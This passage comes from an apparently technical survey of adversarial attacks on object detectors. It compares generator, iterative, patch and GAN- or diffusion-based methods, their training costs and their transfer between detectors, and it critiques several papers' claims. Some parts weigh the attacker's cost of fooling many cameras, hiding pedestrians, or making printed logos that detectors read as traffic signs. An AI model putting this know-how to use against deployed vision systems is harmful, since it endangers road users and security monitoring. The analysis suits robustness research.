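**New classes.** UEA's attention weights focus the attack on regions where the surrogate proposes objects. A proposal network trained on the 20 VOC classes may treat a traffic cone as background, and training would then do little to make the generator disrupt it. The class loss is even more restricted, because the surrogate has no score for a class it wasn't trained on. The attacker therefore needs a surrogate that covers the new classes to train against them, but can still run the old generator on images that contain them.

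UEA's published training objective names two VGG16 layers, so it can't be used unchanged to train against a detector with a different backbone. In tests by Chow and colleagues, however, UEA's images also worked on two YOLOv3 detectors with other backbones. In the TransRPN paper, Li and colleagues object that UEA was designed only for VGG16 and is "not applicable to object detectors with different base networks". This is right about training but too strong about which detectors the images can attack. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more carefully that Wei and colleagues had validated UEA only on VGG16 detectors, which was true of the original experiments.

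An attacker using TransRPN also has to choose layers for each backbone. Li and colleagues used three convolutional layers in VGG16 and the first three residual blocks in each ResNet. Correcting a bad choice takes less computation with TransRPN than with UEA, because the attacker can test another set of layers by running at most 20 steps on each of a few images, instead of training a new generator for every test.

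UEA produces images of a fixed size, but they can be enlarged to attack detectors that take larger inputs. When Chow and colleagues did this, the attack still did considerable damage. Li and colleagues again overstate UEA's limits when they say that a 300 by 300 image can't attack a detector that takes 512 by 512. TransRPN doesn't need this resizing because a region proposal network accepts images of any size.

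Li and colleagues make the same complaint about DR, an iterative attack that doesn't use a generator, because its ImageNet classifier fixes the image at 224 by 224. A generator made up only of convolutions can usually process images of other sizes without retraining. None of these teams reports trying this with UEA, so it isn't known whether it would work better than enlarging the output.

### GE-AdvGAN is fast, but its training time is missing

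Many claims that generators need little compute are based only on the time they take to produce an image. *GE-AdvGAN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a clear example. It modifies AdvGAN, the generator attack on classifiers, by changing the signal that the generator learns from.

AdvGAN's generator learns from the surrogate's gradient on the altered image, which can depend heavily on quirks of the surrogate. GE-AdvGAN replaces this gradient with an average over several variants of the image. To make a variant, the program adds a little noise to the altered image x + G(x) and applies the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It multiplies the strength of each pattern by a random number close to 1 and converts the result back into an image x_i. The replacement gradient is

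g = −sign[(1/N) Σ_i ∂L(x_i, y)/∂x_i],

where L is the surrogate's loss, y is the correct label and N is the number of variants. A pixel change that helps on only one variant tends to cancel out, while a change that helps on most of them survives. The minus sign is there because the attack has to raise the classifier's loss, whereas generator training works by lowering a number. The discriminator stays as it was.

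This made AdvGAN transfer much better. With an Inception-v3 classifier as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, GE-AdvGAN fooled six other classifiers on 81% of images on average, compared with 38% for AdvGAN and 62% for NAA, the strongest iterative attack in the comparison. All of the models were classifiers, so these results don't directly measure transfer to detectors.

Zhu and colleagues report that GE-AdvGAN altered 2,217.7 images per second on an RTX 2080 Ti, while the iterative attacks altered between 1.3 and 13.4. They left out the training time because, they say, the generator needs to be trained only once. They report 60 training passes but not how long these took.

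The omission seems to matter, judging by a rough count. The program needs N new gradients for every training image on each pass, and it can't prepare the variants in advance because they depend on the generator's current output. Zhu and colleagues set N to 10, although 15 and 20 worked better in their own tests. The only image set they describe is 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. If the generator trained on 1,000 images, 60 passes with 10 variants per image required 600,000 gradient computations. A ten-step iterative attack could alter 60,000 images with the same number of computations.

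The experiment was much smaller than that, with only 1,000 test images. At 1.3 images per second, NAA would need about 13 minutes to attack them all. NAA was therefore the faster attack overall, unless the generator trained in less than 13 minutes.

GE-AdvGAN also needed some tuning for each surrogate. Training used stronger random scaling for Inception-v3 than for the other three surrogates, and different generator learning rates for Inception-ResNet-v2. A larger change of surrogate produced a weaker generator, although training ran without difficulty. In the follow-up, *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+*, the average success rate on other models was between 74% and 81% with the four convolutional surrogates but only 49% with MaxViT, which uses attention layers. GE-AdvGAN++, an improved version with a different replacement gradient, raised the MaxViT figure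 to 69%.

The follow-up lists the same speed, 2,217.7 images per second, for GE-AdvGAN++, but the speed of the momentum attack MIM fell from 7.4 images per second in the first paper to 2.83 in the second. The team may have reused the generator's figure but measured the other attacks again under new conditions, which would make the ratio between the generator's speed and theirs unreliable.

The generator is clearly smaller, with weights that take up 0.33 MB compared with 91 to 230 MB for the surrogates. An attacker could therefore train it on a powerful machine and then run it on a small device, whereas an iterative attack needs the whole surrogate every time it runs.

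### How many images does a generator need to pay off?

A generator saves time once it has altered enough images to make up for its training. If training takes T seconds, an iterative attack takes t_i seconds per image and the generator takes t_g, the break-even number of images is

n = T / (t_i − t_g).

Wei and colleagues measured 0.01 seconds per image for UEA and 9.3 for DAG, so UEA's generator makes up for each hour of training after about 390 images (3,600/9.29). Chow and colleagues compared UEA with TOG, which is faster than DAG. Excluding detection time, UEA took 0.03 seconds per image and TOG took 1.54, so UEA needs about 2,400 images to make up for each hour of training.

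| Comparison | Seconds saved per image | Images needed per hour of training |
|---|---|---|
| UEA and DAG, times from Wei and colleagues | 9.29 | 390 |
| UEA and DAG, times from Chow and colleagues | 7.82 | 460 |
| UEA and RAP, times from Chow and colleagues | 3.87 | 930 |
| UEA and TOG, times from Chow and colleagues | 1.51 | 2,400 |
| GE-AdvGAN and NAA (classifiers) | 0.77 | 4,700 |
| GE-AdvGAN and MIM (classifiers) | 0.13 | 27,000 |
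| GE-AdvGAN and FDA (classifiers) | 0.07 | 49,000 |

For UEA alone, the answer changes by a factor of six depending on which attack it is compared with. DAG was the natural comparison in 2018, but it was the slowest attack that Chow and colleagues tested, so comparing against it makes training a generator look more worthwhile than comparing against a more recent attack does.

Turning these rates into a total requires UEA's training time, which Wei and colleagues do not give, but it can be estimated from the number of gradient computations. The generator reached its best weights after six passes over 5,011 images, which required about 30,000 gradients through Faster R-CNN. TOG computes ten in 1.54 seconds. At that speed, 30,000 would take about 1.3 hours, and UEA would take less total time than TOG after about 3,000 images.

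This estimate leaves out the time to run and update the generator and discriminator, and any passes after the sixth. But each gradient should take less time on 300-pixel training images than it did for TOG on 600-pixel ones. The true figure could easily be twice or half this estimate, but it is unlikely to be days.

Three thousand is a lot of photographs, so an attacker who wants to alter a few hundred would finish sooner with TOG. But it is only two minutes of video at 25 frames per second. The attacker can also train a generator in advance, an advantage the formula doesn't capture. TOG is too slow for live video of any length, while UEA, at 0.03 seconds per frame, can roughly keep up.

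If the attacker has to tune the loss weights by trying the 27 combinations from the earlier example, training takes about 35 hours and the break-even point rises to more than 80,000 images, or 55 minutes of video. The work of finding a surrogate has little effect on the comparison, since DAG and TOG need one too.

The calculation also assumes that both attacks produce equally useful images, but they rarely do. UEA transferred much better than TOG from the same surrogate, but its changes were far more visible. A generator also doesn't always save much time. Wu and colleagues describe dSVA's speed only as comparable to that of iterative attacks, "if not faster". If a generator saves almost no time per image, only better transfer can justify 7 hours of training.

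Each time a generator must be retrained, the attacker has to alter more images before it saves time overall. Suppose an attacker wants to alter 200 images from each of 50 different cameras. A single UEA generator would take an estimated 1.3 hours to train and would then alter all 10,000 images about 4.2 hours faster than TOG. If each camera needed its own generator, training would take about 65 hours to achieve the same 4.2-hour saving.

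## Can retraining be avoided?

An attacker who faces 50 different cameras would rather have one generator for all of them, or no training at all. Researchers have tried three ways to achieve this. Some train one generator on a large image collection and reuse it on other datasets and tasks. Others make perturbations against image classifiers, which are easier to obtain than detectors, and apply them to detectors. A third group leaves a pretrained image generator unchanged and searches for an input that makes it produce something the detector gets wrong. Each approach removes one burden of a GAN attack such as UEA but adds or keeps another.

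### One generator for many datasets

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained generators on paintings, comics and chest X-rays, then used them to alter ImageNet photographs. Their attack, which later papers call CDA, keeps every pixel change within a fixed limit. A pretrained classifier with fixed weights replaces the discriminator, so only the generator is trained.

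The training loss compares the classifier's scores on the clean image, a, with its scores on the altered one, a′. If y is the correct class, training adjusts the generator to raise

L = −log[exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σ_k exp(a′_k − a_k)].

Ordinary cross-entropy uses only a′. Suppose a two-class classifier scores a dog photograph 10 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", and the altered version 7 and 5. It still classifies the altered version as a dog with some confidence, so the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the dog score is only about 0.12 in size. Naseer and colleagues' "relativistic" loss uses the changes in the scores, −3 and +3, and its gradient is almost 1 in size. The generator therefore gets a much stronger training signal while the classifier is still right. When they trained a generator on paintings against a ResNet-152, this loss raised the share of ImageNet photographs that fooled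 VGG-16 from 79% to 87%.

The abstract reports success rates as high as 99% with a budget of 10. The generators that reached such rates trained on unusual images but against ImageNet classifiers, so only the images came from a different domain. A stricter test used ChexNet, a chest X-ray classifier, as the surrogate, and the attacker had no ImageNet model. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs on which each attack fooled the victim.

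| Attack (budget 10) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.6 | 18.1 | 17.1 |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1 | 31.5 | 29.0 |
| Generator trained on chest X-rays | 40.8 | 22.0 | 20.5 |

When the attack was trained on X-rays against a surrogate model also trained on X-rays, it beat random noise by only about 4 percentage points on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Training on images from the wrong domain apparently does little harm, but using a surrogate from the wrong domain removes most of the attack's effect.

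*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (BIA; Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) transfers in the opposite direction, from ImageNet, which has large amounts of public data and many public trained models, to classifiers of other image collections. Its generator makes one pass over about 1.2 million photographs and learns to lower the cosine similarity between the clean and altered images' features at a middle layer of the surrogate. TransRPN does much the same without a generator.

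Two optional additions prepare the generator for unfamiliar data. The first randomly shifts the brightness and contrast of the training images before the surrogate processes them, because these properties differ between datasets. Pixel values in ImageNet, for example, vary about twice as much as in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The second averages all the feature maps at the chosen layer and uses the result to weight the loss, which reduces the influence of a few maps that respond to the wrong part of the image. On seven unfamiliar datasets, the improved versions beat earlier attacks by up to 7.7% on average for broad classes and 25.9% for fine ones, such as bird species.

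The attack involves one training run, which took up to 4 hours when Wu and colleagues repeated it on a consumer graphics card. An attacker may be able to skip this run, because the code page for CDA, *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"*, lists pretrained generators.

### GAMA's test on detectors

CDA and BIA were designed for classifiers, which usually deal with one main object per image. *GAMA* (2022), by Aich, Ta and colleagues, adapts the generator to scenes with several objects. Its training uses CLIP, a public OpenAI model that represents the content of images and text as lists of numbers (embeddings) in a shared space. These embeddings help train the generator to push the altered image's features away from the clean image's.

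With CLIP, the attacker also doesn't have to search for the best surrogate layer to attack. TAP, an earlier generator attack on middle-layer features, finds that layer by training a separate generator for each candidate, about five per surrogate. GAMA instead uses a layer whose output has the same length as CLIP's embedding. In its supplementary material, *GAMA* (2022) reports training times of about 1 hour on PASCAL VOC and 10 hours on MS-COCO with one RTX 3090, so trying five layers on MS-COCO would take about 50 hours.

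The same document reports a test on object detectors with a perturbation budget of 10. The team trained the generators on COCO, with a classifier as the surrogate, and attacked Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, DETR and Deformable DETR. The baselines were TAP, CDA, BIA and GAP (Poursaeed et al.). The table gives the four detectors' average mAP, which was 0.594 without an attack.

| Attack | VGG19 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate | DenseNet-169 surrogate |
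|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 0.311 | 0.134 | 0.245 |
| CDA | 0.327 | 0.283 | 0.277 |
| TAP | 0.113 | 0.132 | 0.152 |
| BIA | 0.223 | 0.129 | 0.225 |
| GAMA | 0.187 | 0.117 | 0.056 |

GAMA's relative mAP drop ranged from 69% to 91%. It was the best of the five attacks with two surrogates, but TAP clearly beat it with VGG19. The test has no random-noise control. However, noise of the same budget did little damage in the evaluation by Nguyen and colleagues, so noise is unlikely to explain drops this large.

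UEA changed the images far more than GAMA did, but the two attacks faced different detectors, so their results don't show which is stronger. GAMA's results show that a generator's attacks can transfer well with a small perturbation budget and without a detector as the surrogate. The iterative attack OSFD did slightly better with half of GAMA's perturbation budget, but it needed a surrogate detector and many steps per image.

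GAMA's detection test changed the task but not the dataset. The generator was trained on COCO and attacked COCO images, so the test doesn't show whether a generator still works on a different dataset. Aich and colleagues tested that on classifiers that name all the objects in an image. The next table combines several of their results and gives the average accuracy of six victim models in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

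| Surrogate | Tested on VOC: trained on VOC | Tested on VOC: trained on COCO | Tested on COCO: trained on COCO | Tested on COCO: trained on VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 82.7 | 82.7 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| VGG19 | 32.7 | 36.2 | 18.5 | 16.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 27.4 | 27.9 |
| DenseNet-169 | 49.2 | 23.3 | 14.3 | 30.5 |

With VGG19 and ResNet-152, retraining on the victim's dataset changed accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, and in one case it made the attack less effective. With DenseNet-169, the generator trained on COCO was much more effective on both datasets than the one trained on VOC. An attacker who already had a COCO generator would therefore have gained little from retraining on VOC, and with DenseNet-169 retraining would have made the attack much less effective.

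This is the best evidence that an attacker can avoid retraining, but both datasets consist of everyday photographs, and COCO's 80 classes include the 20 in VOC. None of these experiments trains a generator on photographs and then uses it to attack a detector on, say, thermal images. CDA's weak results with an X-ray surrogate suggest that this would be much harder. For ordinary photographs, one training run of about 10 hours can replace a run for each dataset, but the attacker still needs a suitable surrogate classifier.

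### Patterns and patches made against classifiers

GAMA still has to process each image separately, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern applied to every image. In *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made such patterns against classifiers and tested them on detectors.

They used the generator method of Poursaeed and colleagues, training the generator to push an ImageNet classifier towards its least likely label. The budget was 20, twice GAMA's. Since the pattern was smaller than the photographs, they either stretched it to fit or tiled it.

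A ResNet generator trained against DenseNet-169 produced the most effective pattern. When tiled, it lowered YOLOv3's mAP on COCO from 40.9 to 10.0 (a relative drop of 76%) and Faster R-CNN's on VOC from 69.5 to 24.1 (65%). Tiling worked better than stretching in every test of the ResNet generator, perhaps because stretching blurs fine detail.

The best pattern came from training on only the first 50 ImageNet classes. It lowered YOLOv3's mAP by 31 points and Faster R-CNN's by 45, while the same set-up trained on all 1,000 classes lowered them by 19 and 21. Training took between two hours and seven days depending on the number of images, so the attacker would have done better with one of the shorter runs.

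It isn't clear how much of the damage the classifier contributed, because the study has no random-noise control. This gap is serious because a second generator, a recursive U-Net, made patterns that had exactly the same effect whether it trained on 10 classes or 1,000, and almost the same effect whichever classifier it trained against. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the recursive design is responsible, but if the U-Net produced nearly the same pattern every time, training hardly influenced the pattern. The U-Net's patterns still removed about half of each detector's mAP. A fairly generic texture with a budget of 20 may therefore cause much of the damage, and the gain from attacking a classifier could be closer to the 11 or so points that separate the best pattern from the U-Net's.

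Reusing published patches would take even less computation. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested five detectors on COCO images carrying ten patches from a 2023 benchmark, with and without added image noise. The patches had been optimised against the older classifiers AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet.

| Victim | Clean mAP | Patch | Patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 |
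| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 |

In relative terms, the patches alone lowered mAP by 8% to 9%, and the patches with noise lowered it by 33% to 57%. Kumar and Agarwal conclude that the combination transfers from classification to detection. But they did not test noise alone on the detectors, and it may account for nearly all of the additional damage. They give no noise-only results for classifiers either, so their claim that noise makes the patches more effective has the same weakness.

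Even the 8% to 9% drops may not reflect an adversarial effect, because the study includes no plain patch of the same size as a control. The drops are nearly identical on five different detectors, which would be expected if the patches mostly worked by hiding what was behind them. The patches were already weaker against newer classifiers. They cut accuracy from 76% to 30% on ResNet-18, one of their original targets, but from 83% to 61% on ResNet-50 and only from 85% to 83% on the transformer ViT-B/16.

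Using classifiers as surrogates can work, since GAMA did so with strong results. Reusing an existing patch avoids training entirely, but there is little evidence that the resulting attack is effective.

### Searching a frozen GAN

An ordinary GAN, not trained for attacks, turns a latent code z (a short list of random numbers) into an image like those it trained on, such as a logo or a dog. An attacker can freeze the GAN and search for a code whose image fools the detector. This needs no generator training, and the image can look harmless rather than noisy.

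Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, used a public logo GAN to make logos that detectors report as traffic signs. They place the logo on a street image x and adjust z by gradient descent to lower

L = −Σ_i log P[detector labels proposal i as c] + κ D(z).

The first part is small when the detector reports the chosen sign class c. It sums over all the proposals because the attacker doesn't know in advance which one will cover the logo. The second part keeps the code typical of those the GAN met in training, where each entry came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With μ and σ² as the mean and variance of the entries in z,

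D(z) = log(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2.

With μ = 0, this is 0 when σ = 1 and about 0.81 when σ = 2. When the team left it out, the search moved to unusual codes and the logos looked artificial.

The search counted as a success if, within 2,000 steps, the detector's confidence stayed above 90% for five steps in a row. It succeeded in 67% of cases on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone, 76% on one with Inception v2, and only 5% on an SSD with MobileNet. After a failure, the attacker can restart from another random code, but each new attempt requires additional computation.

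This search needs the detector's gradients, so a black-box attacker has to run it on a surrogate. Between the two Faster R-CNNs, 51% and 64% of the logos transferred, but from them to SSD, 17% and 28% did. All three detectors had learned the same sign categories, so an attacker with no surrogate for traffic signs would first have to train one. The samples may also have been small, since the transfer rates for logos made on SSD, 21% and 39%, match 6 and 11 logos out of 28.

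Some of the logos also worked when printed. The team printed nine at 20 by 20 centimetres and photographed them from six positions. The Faster R-CNNs often detected the intended sign with 99% confidence, while two ordinary logos produced no detections.

Hu and colleagues (2021) used the same idea to hide people. They used the detector's gradients to search a pretrained GAN's latent space for a natural-looking patch that a person could wear. This also requires a detector that the attacker can inspect.

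### BBNP replaces gradients with queries

*Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) describes BBNP, an attack that needs no gradients. It searches the latent space of a BigGAN pretrained on ImageNet, using only the victim detector's outputs. Each latent code has 120 entries, while the 128 by 128 patch it produces has 49,152 colour values, so there are far fewer numbers to adjust than in a search over pixels.

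In each round, BBNP adds n small random vectors ε_i to the current code, draws the n patches and measures the loss L_i of each on the detector. It then estimates the gradient as

g = (1/nσ) Σ_i L_i ε_i,

where σ is the size of the random changes, and moves the code in the opposite direction. A change that makes the detector more confident about a person gets a large weight, so the search moves away from it. The loss adds up the confidence scores of the boxes labelled as people, so BBNP doesn't work if the victim returns only boxes and labels. Further terms make the patch smooth and keep it recognisable as a chosen ImageNet class, with the help of a public ResNet-50.

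The drawback is the number of queries. Lapid and colleagues set a budget of 110,000, based on 110 candidate patches in each of 1,000 rounds. That figure is the number of candidates, but their formula averages the loss over a set of training photographs. If the attack tries each candidate on ten photographs, it has to send the victim detector 1.1 million images.

In the tests, the patches covered a quarter of each person's bounding box in photographs from the INRIA dataset. The table shows average precision for people, in percent. The random search, which changes pixels without a GAN, achieved so little that its result roughly shows the effect of simply covering part of the person.

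| Victim | No attack | Random pixel search | White-box patch by Hu and colleagues | BBNP on this victim | BBNP patches from the other four, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 16.9 | 23.2 | 41.7 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0 | 79.6 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 50.7 |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0 | 73.6 | 36.1 | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| SSD-L | 72.4 | 67.4 | 35.9 | 37.2 | 52.2 |
| L-DETR | 95.4 | 88.7 | 86.6 | 57.3 | 77.9 |

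BBNP came close to the white-box patch on three detectors and beat it on the other two, by a wide margin on the transformer L-DETR. It also beat all five black-box attacks in the comparison. One of these, a random search of the same latent space, left Tiny-YOLOv3 at 68.2, so the GAN alone doesn't explain the result. (The paper also says that BBNP beat both of its white-box rivals on YOLOv5s and SSD-L. In fact it beat only one of them on each, because an older patch without a GAN reached 25.6 on YOLOv5s.)

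However, the BBNP figures are the best of eight runs with different settings. On L-DETR, the eight runs left scores between 57.3 and 77.7. An attacker who wanted the best result would have to run all eight settings, which would take up to 880,000 candidates per victim.

The last column shows why a new victim usually calls for a new search. Patches transferred from other detectors lowered average precision, but searching on the victim itself lowered it by a further 12 to 34 points. On L-DETR, the transferred patches were no better on average than the worst of the eight direct runs.

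Only some transfer attacks require the attacker to know the victim's training data and architecture and to train or fine-tune a surrogate. GAMA fooled two transformer detectors using a convolutional classifier, and several iterative attacks need only a downloaded detector. Lapid and colleagues treat this knowledge and training as requirements of transfer attacks in general, and argue that they make such attacks less realistic than their own, BBNP. BBNP queries the victim instead of using a surrogate, and the victim's owner may limit or charge for queries.

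The patches did look fairly natural. Forty people rated three patches from each method for naturalness on a scale from 0 to 100. BBNP's averaged 72, Hu and colleagues' 60 and the older patches 15. But one of Hu and colleagues' patches scored 100 and another scored 25, so the choice of picture seems to matter as much as the method.

### Diffusion models take over from GANs

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. Latent diffusion models do this on a compressed version of the image. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) claims to be the first work to make natural-looking patches against detectors this way. It describes a trade-off between how real a patch looks and how well it fools the detector, much like the one Kotuliak and colleagues controlled with κ. Later that year, *Natural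 Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) also used a pretrained model and reported more natural patches.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, list four diffusion attacks on object detectors, and all four leave the diffusion model's weights frozen. They differ in where they intervene:

- One changes the latent code under random transformations, so that the patch survives printing.
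- One alters the wave patterns that make up the latent code at the last denoising step, and produces patches that resemble brand logos.
- One starts from a picture the user chooses and changes only a masked part of its code, for patches on T-shirts.
- One adjusts the code at every step and changes the whole image instead of a patch.

The survey mainly covers language models and is not a systematic review, so there may well be more such attacks. It classifies the three patch attacks as white-box. The whole-image attack is grey-box, meaning it uses a surrogate or partial access, and it lowered detectors' mAP by only about 1.5% more than earlier methods.

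Diffusion models have thus improved the images, but the attack still needs a detector to search against. They may even be less suitable than GANs for query-based search. Lapid and colleagues knew of diffusion models but chose a GAN because it has a smaller latent space and generates images faster, which matters when the attack has to generate 110,000 patches.

With a frozen image generator (a GAN or a diffusion model), the amount of work depends mainly on the number of detectors attacked. The number of images matters less than it did in the break-even calculation for UEA, because one finished patch works on many photographs. An attacker who faces 50 different detectors can run 50 searches, or run one and accept weaker results when transferring the patch to the other 49.

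## When do transferred perturbations fail?

Perturbations tend to transfer less well when the victim's backbone differs from the surrogate's, when the two detectors were trained on different data, or when a camera sees a printed patch from a bad angle. It is hard to tell how much each factor matters, because real detectors usually differ in several ways and few researchers have varied one factor while holding the others fixed.

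An attack that does no more damage than random noise or a plain grey patch has not transferred at all.

### Detector design

Nguyen and colleagues built perturbations on each of seven detectors and tested them against all seven. This gives 49 pairs of surrogate and victim, including seven in which both are the same model. All the detectors had weights trained on COCO, and every attack used the same 500 COCO photographs and a perturbation budget of 10 out of 255, so the pairs differ only in the detectors. The attack, EBAD, can combine several surrogates and check its result on the victim up to ten times, which gives it a slight advantage over a pure transfer attack.

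The table gives the relative mAP drop for each victim. The noise figures come from a separate run on 5,000 images.

| Victim | Built on the victim itself | Best other surrogate | Worst other surrogate | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 17.4% | 14.0% (RetinaNet) | 7.8% (YOLOv3, MobileNet) | 5.9% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 27.4% | 19.1% (Faster R-CNN) | 7.1% (YOLOv3, MobileNet) | 5.8% |
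| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 18.3% | 7.7% (RetinaNet) | 5.9% (GLIP) | 4.4% |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 8.0% | 8.8% (RetinaNet) | 7.2% (FCOS) | 5.5% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 22.8% | 6.2% (YOLOv3, MobileNet) | 3.8% (RetinaNet) | 2.8% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 43.4% | 7.6% (YOLOv3, Darknet-53) | 3.0% (RetinaNet) | 2.4% |
| GLIP, Swin-T | 14.9% | 5.3% (FCOS) | 3.0% (DETR) | 3.3% |

Attacks transferred best from Faster R-CNN to RetinaNet. Adversarial images made using DETR harmed GLIP, a detector pretrained on images paired with text, no more than random noise did. For many of the other pairs, the attacks beat random noise by only two or three percentage points.

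A detector's vulnerability to perturbations made with its own gradients poorly predicts its vulnerability to perturbations made with another model's. YOLOv3 with MobileNet lost 43% of its mAP when it was the surrogate, the largest such loss among the seven models, but only 4% on average when the other six were the surrogates, the smallest such loss. DETR lost slightly more mAP to images perturbed using RetinaNet than to images perturbed using DETR itself.

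These figures for the 49 pairs help show which combinations are harder, but they are a poor guide to how much damage a good transfer attack can do, because EBAD was weak in this test even against its own surrogates. EBAD tries to give objects particular wrong labels, which mAP measures only roughly. OSFD did far more damage to unseen detectors with half the budget, though it used many more steps.

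Transformer detectors are an obvious place to look for failures, since they have no proposals and no NMS. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, built perturbations on four versions of DETR and tested them on the other three and on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. They report a transfer rate,

TR = (AP lost by the victim) / (AP lost by the surrogate),

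where AP is average precision over the usual ten IoU thresholds. With the iterative attack PGD, images built on the DETR with ResNet-50 had transfer rates of 106% to 109% on the other DETRs and 55% on Faster R-CNN. Nazeri and colleagues call the transfer to Faster R-CNN limited. It is limited next to the transfer within the DETR family, but far above the few percent that DAG and RAP achieved between detectors in the tests by Chow and colleagues.

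The transfer rate can also mislead. A weak attack that does little to the surrogate can score well by doing nearly as little to the victim. Multiplying each rate by the surrogate's loss gives the damage to Faster R-CNN itself:

| Attack built on DETR, COCO images | DETR's AP (clean: 0.420) | Transfer rate to Faster R-CNN | Implied loss of AP on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, a single gradient step | 0.293 | 66.9% | 0.085 |
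| PGD, 10 steps | 0.095 | 54.8% | 0.178 |
| C&W, up to 200 steps | 0.105 | 66.7% | 0.210 |
| The team's own attack on DETR | 0.084 | 43.5% | 0.146 |

By the implied losses, FGSM transferred worst to Faster R-CNN of the four attacks Nazeri and colleagues tested, and PGD did about twice as much damage. They nevertheless conclude that FGSM transfers best and may be useful for black-box attacks. Their own attack, which also targets the outputs of DETR's intermediate decoder layers, did the most damage to DETR but less to Faster R-CNN than PGD or C&W. One would expect this if the attack had overfitted to the surrogate.

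The experiment tested transfer in only one direction, from DETR to a convolutional detector, and had no noise control. The attacks also changed the images by different amounts, so the table doesn't compare them at equal perturbation budgets.

### Patches give conflicting answers

*AdvSerial* designed adversarial clothing to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted high above a street. It built patterns on five detectors, all trained on COCO, and tested each pattern on the others. A pattern built on YOLOv5 had a success rate of 87.05% on YOLOv2, but patterns built on YOLO detectors had success rates of only 3.81% to 29.90% on Faster R-CNN. In a related test, plain white, grey and random patterns had a success rate of about 6% on Faster R-CNN, so the least successful YOLO pattern did no better than patterns that were not designed to fool a detector.

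Patterns built on Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, worked in 74.10% to 74.67% of cases on YOLO detectors, but patterns built on YOLO worked in only 16.19% to 61.90% of cases on Deformable DETR. The team attributes this gap to mismatches in the detection heads and training objectives. A mismatch can explain why transfer is weak, but it is the same whichever detector is the surrogate, so it can't explain why transfer is weaker in one direction. Perhaps Deformable DETR is a better surrogate or is harder to attack.

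In its comparison with older attacks, *AdvSerial* reports that its YOLOv2 pattern succeeded in 79% of cases on Faster R-CNN, but in its transfer test no YOLO pattern exceeded 29.90%. The two figures can't both describe the same pattern under the same conditions. The 79% may belong to a pattern built on Faster R-CNN. Either way, the low figures for transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN deserve some caution.

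Transfer is also unreliable within the YOLO family, which includes detectors designed up to eight years apart. With the team's YOLOv2 pattern, YOLOv8n still detected 64% of people and YOLOv12n detected 92%. Six of the seven older patches in the comparison, including T-SEA, left recall at 92% or higher for YOLOv8n, YOLOv10n and YOLOv12n.

Yan and colleagues report much stronger transfer for their patch, TriPatch. They built patches on eight detectors, seven YOLO models and a Faster R-CNN, and tested each patch on all eight, using photographs of people from INRIA and COCO. Their table's heading contradicts their text about which axis shows the victim detectors. The text is probably right, because otherwise a patch built on YOLOv2 would reduce YOLOv4's mAP to 0.08, while a patch built on YOLOv4 itself would reduce it only to 18.87.

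On that reading, where the clean score is 100 by definition, patches built on YOLO detectors reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 32–44 on INRIA and 14–24 on COCO. Patches built on Faster R-CNN reduced the YOLO detectors' mAP to 1–37 on INRIA. Transfer to Faster R-CNN was again the hardest case on INRIA, but the patches still cut its mAP by more than half.

TriPatch's results differ from *AdvSerial*'s partly because the two use different metrics. TriPatch reports mAP, which patches can sharply reduce without hiding anyone, as Cao and colleagues showed, while *AdvSerial* reports success rates. TriPatch is also placed flat on pictures taken from ordinary viewpoints, while AdvSerial's patterns cover clothing photographed from above, where folds and foreshortening distort them.

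TriPatch's comparison also lacks a plain patch as a control, although a grey patch alone had done noticeable damage in the T-SEA experiments. The effect may be larger on COCO. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, found that patches of random noise had a negligible effect on INRIA photographs but lowered mAP much more on COCO, and that plain grey patches also did more harm there. This could account for part of the difference between the two datasets in TriPatch's table, where most scores are lower on COCO. (Yan and colleagues write that their attack was generally more effective on INRIA, which is the reverse of what most of their figures indicate.)

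Bayer and colleagues ran the broadest patch experiment, optimising ten patches on each of 28 real-time detectors and testing all 280 on every detector at the same position and relative size. All 28 detectors used official COCO weights, so the training data was constant. They came from YOLO versions 7 to 10, YOLO-NAS, and RT-DETR, a transformer.

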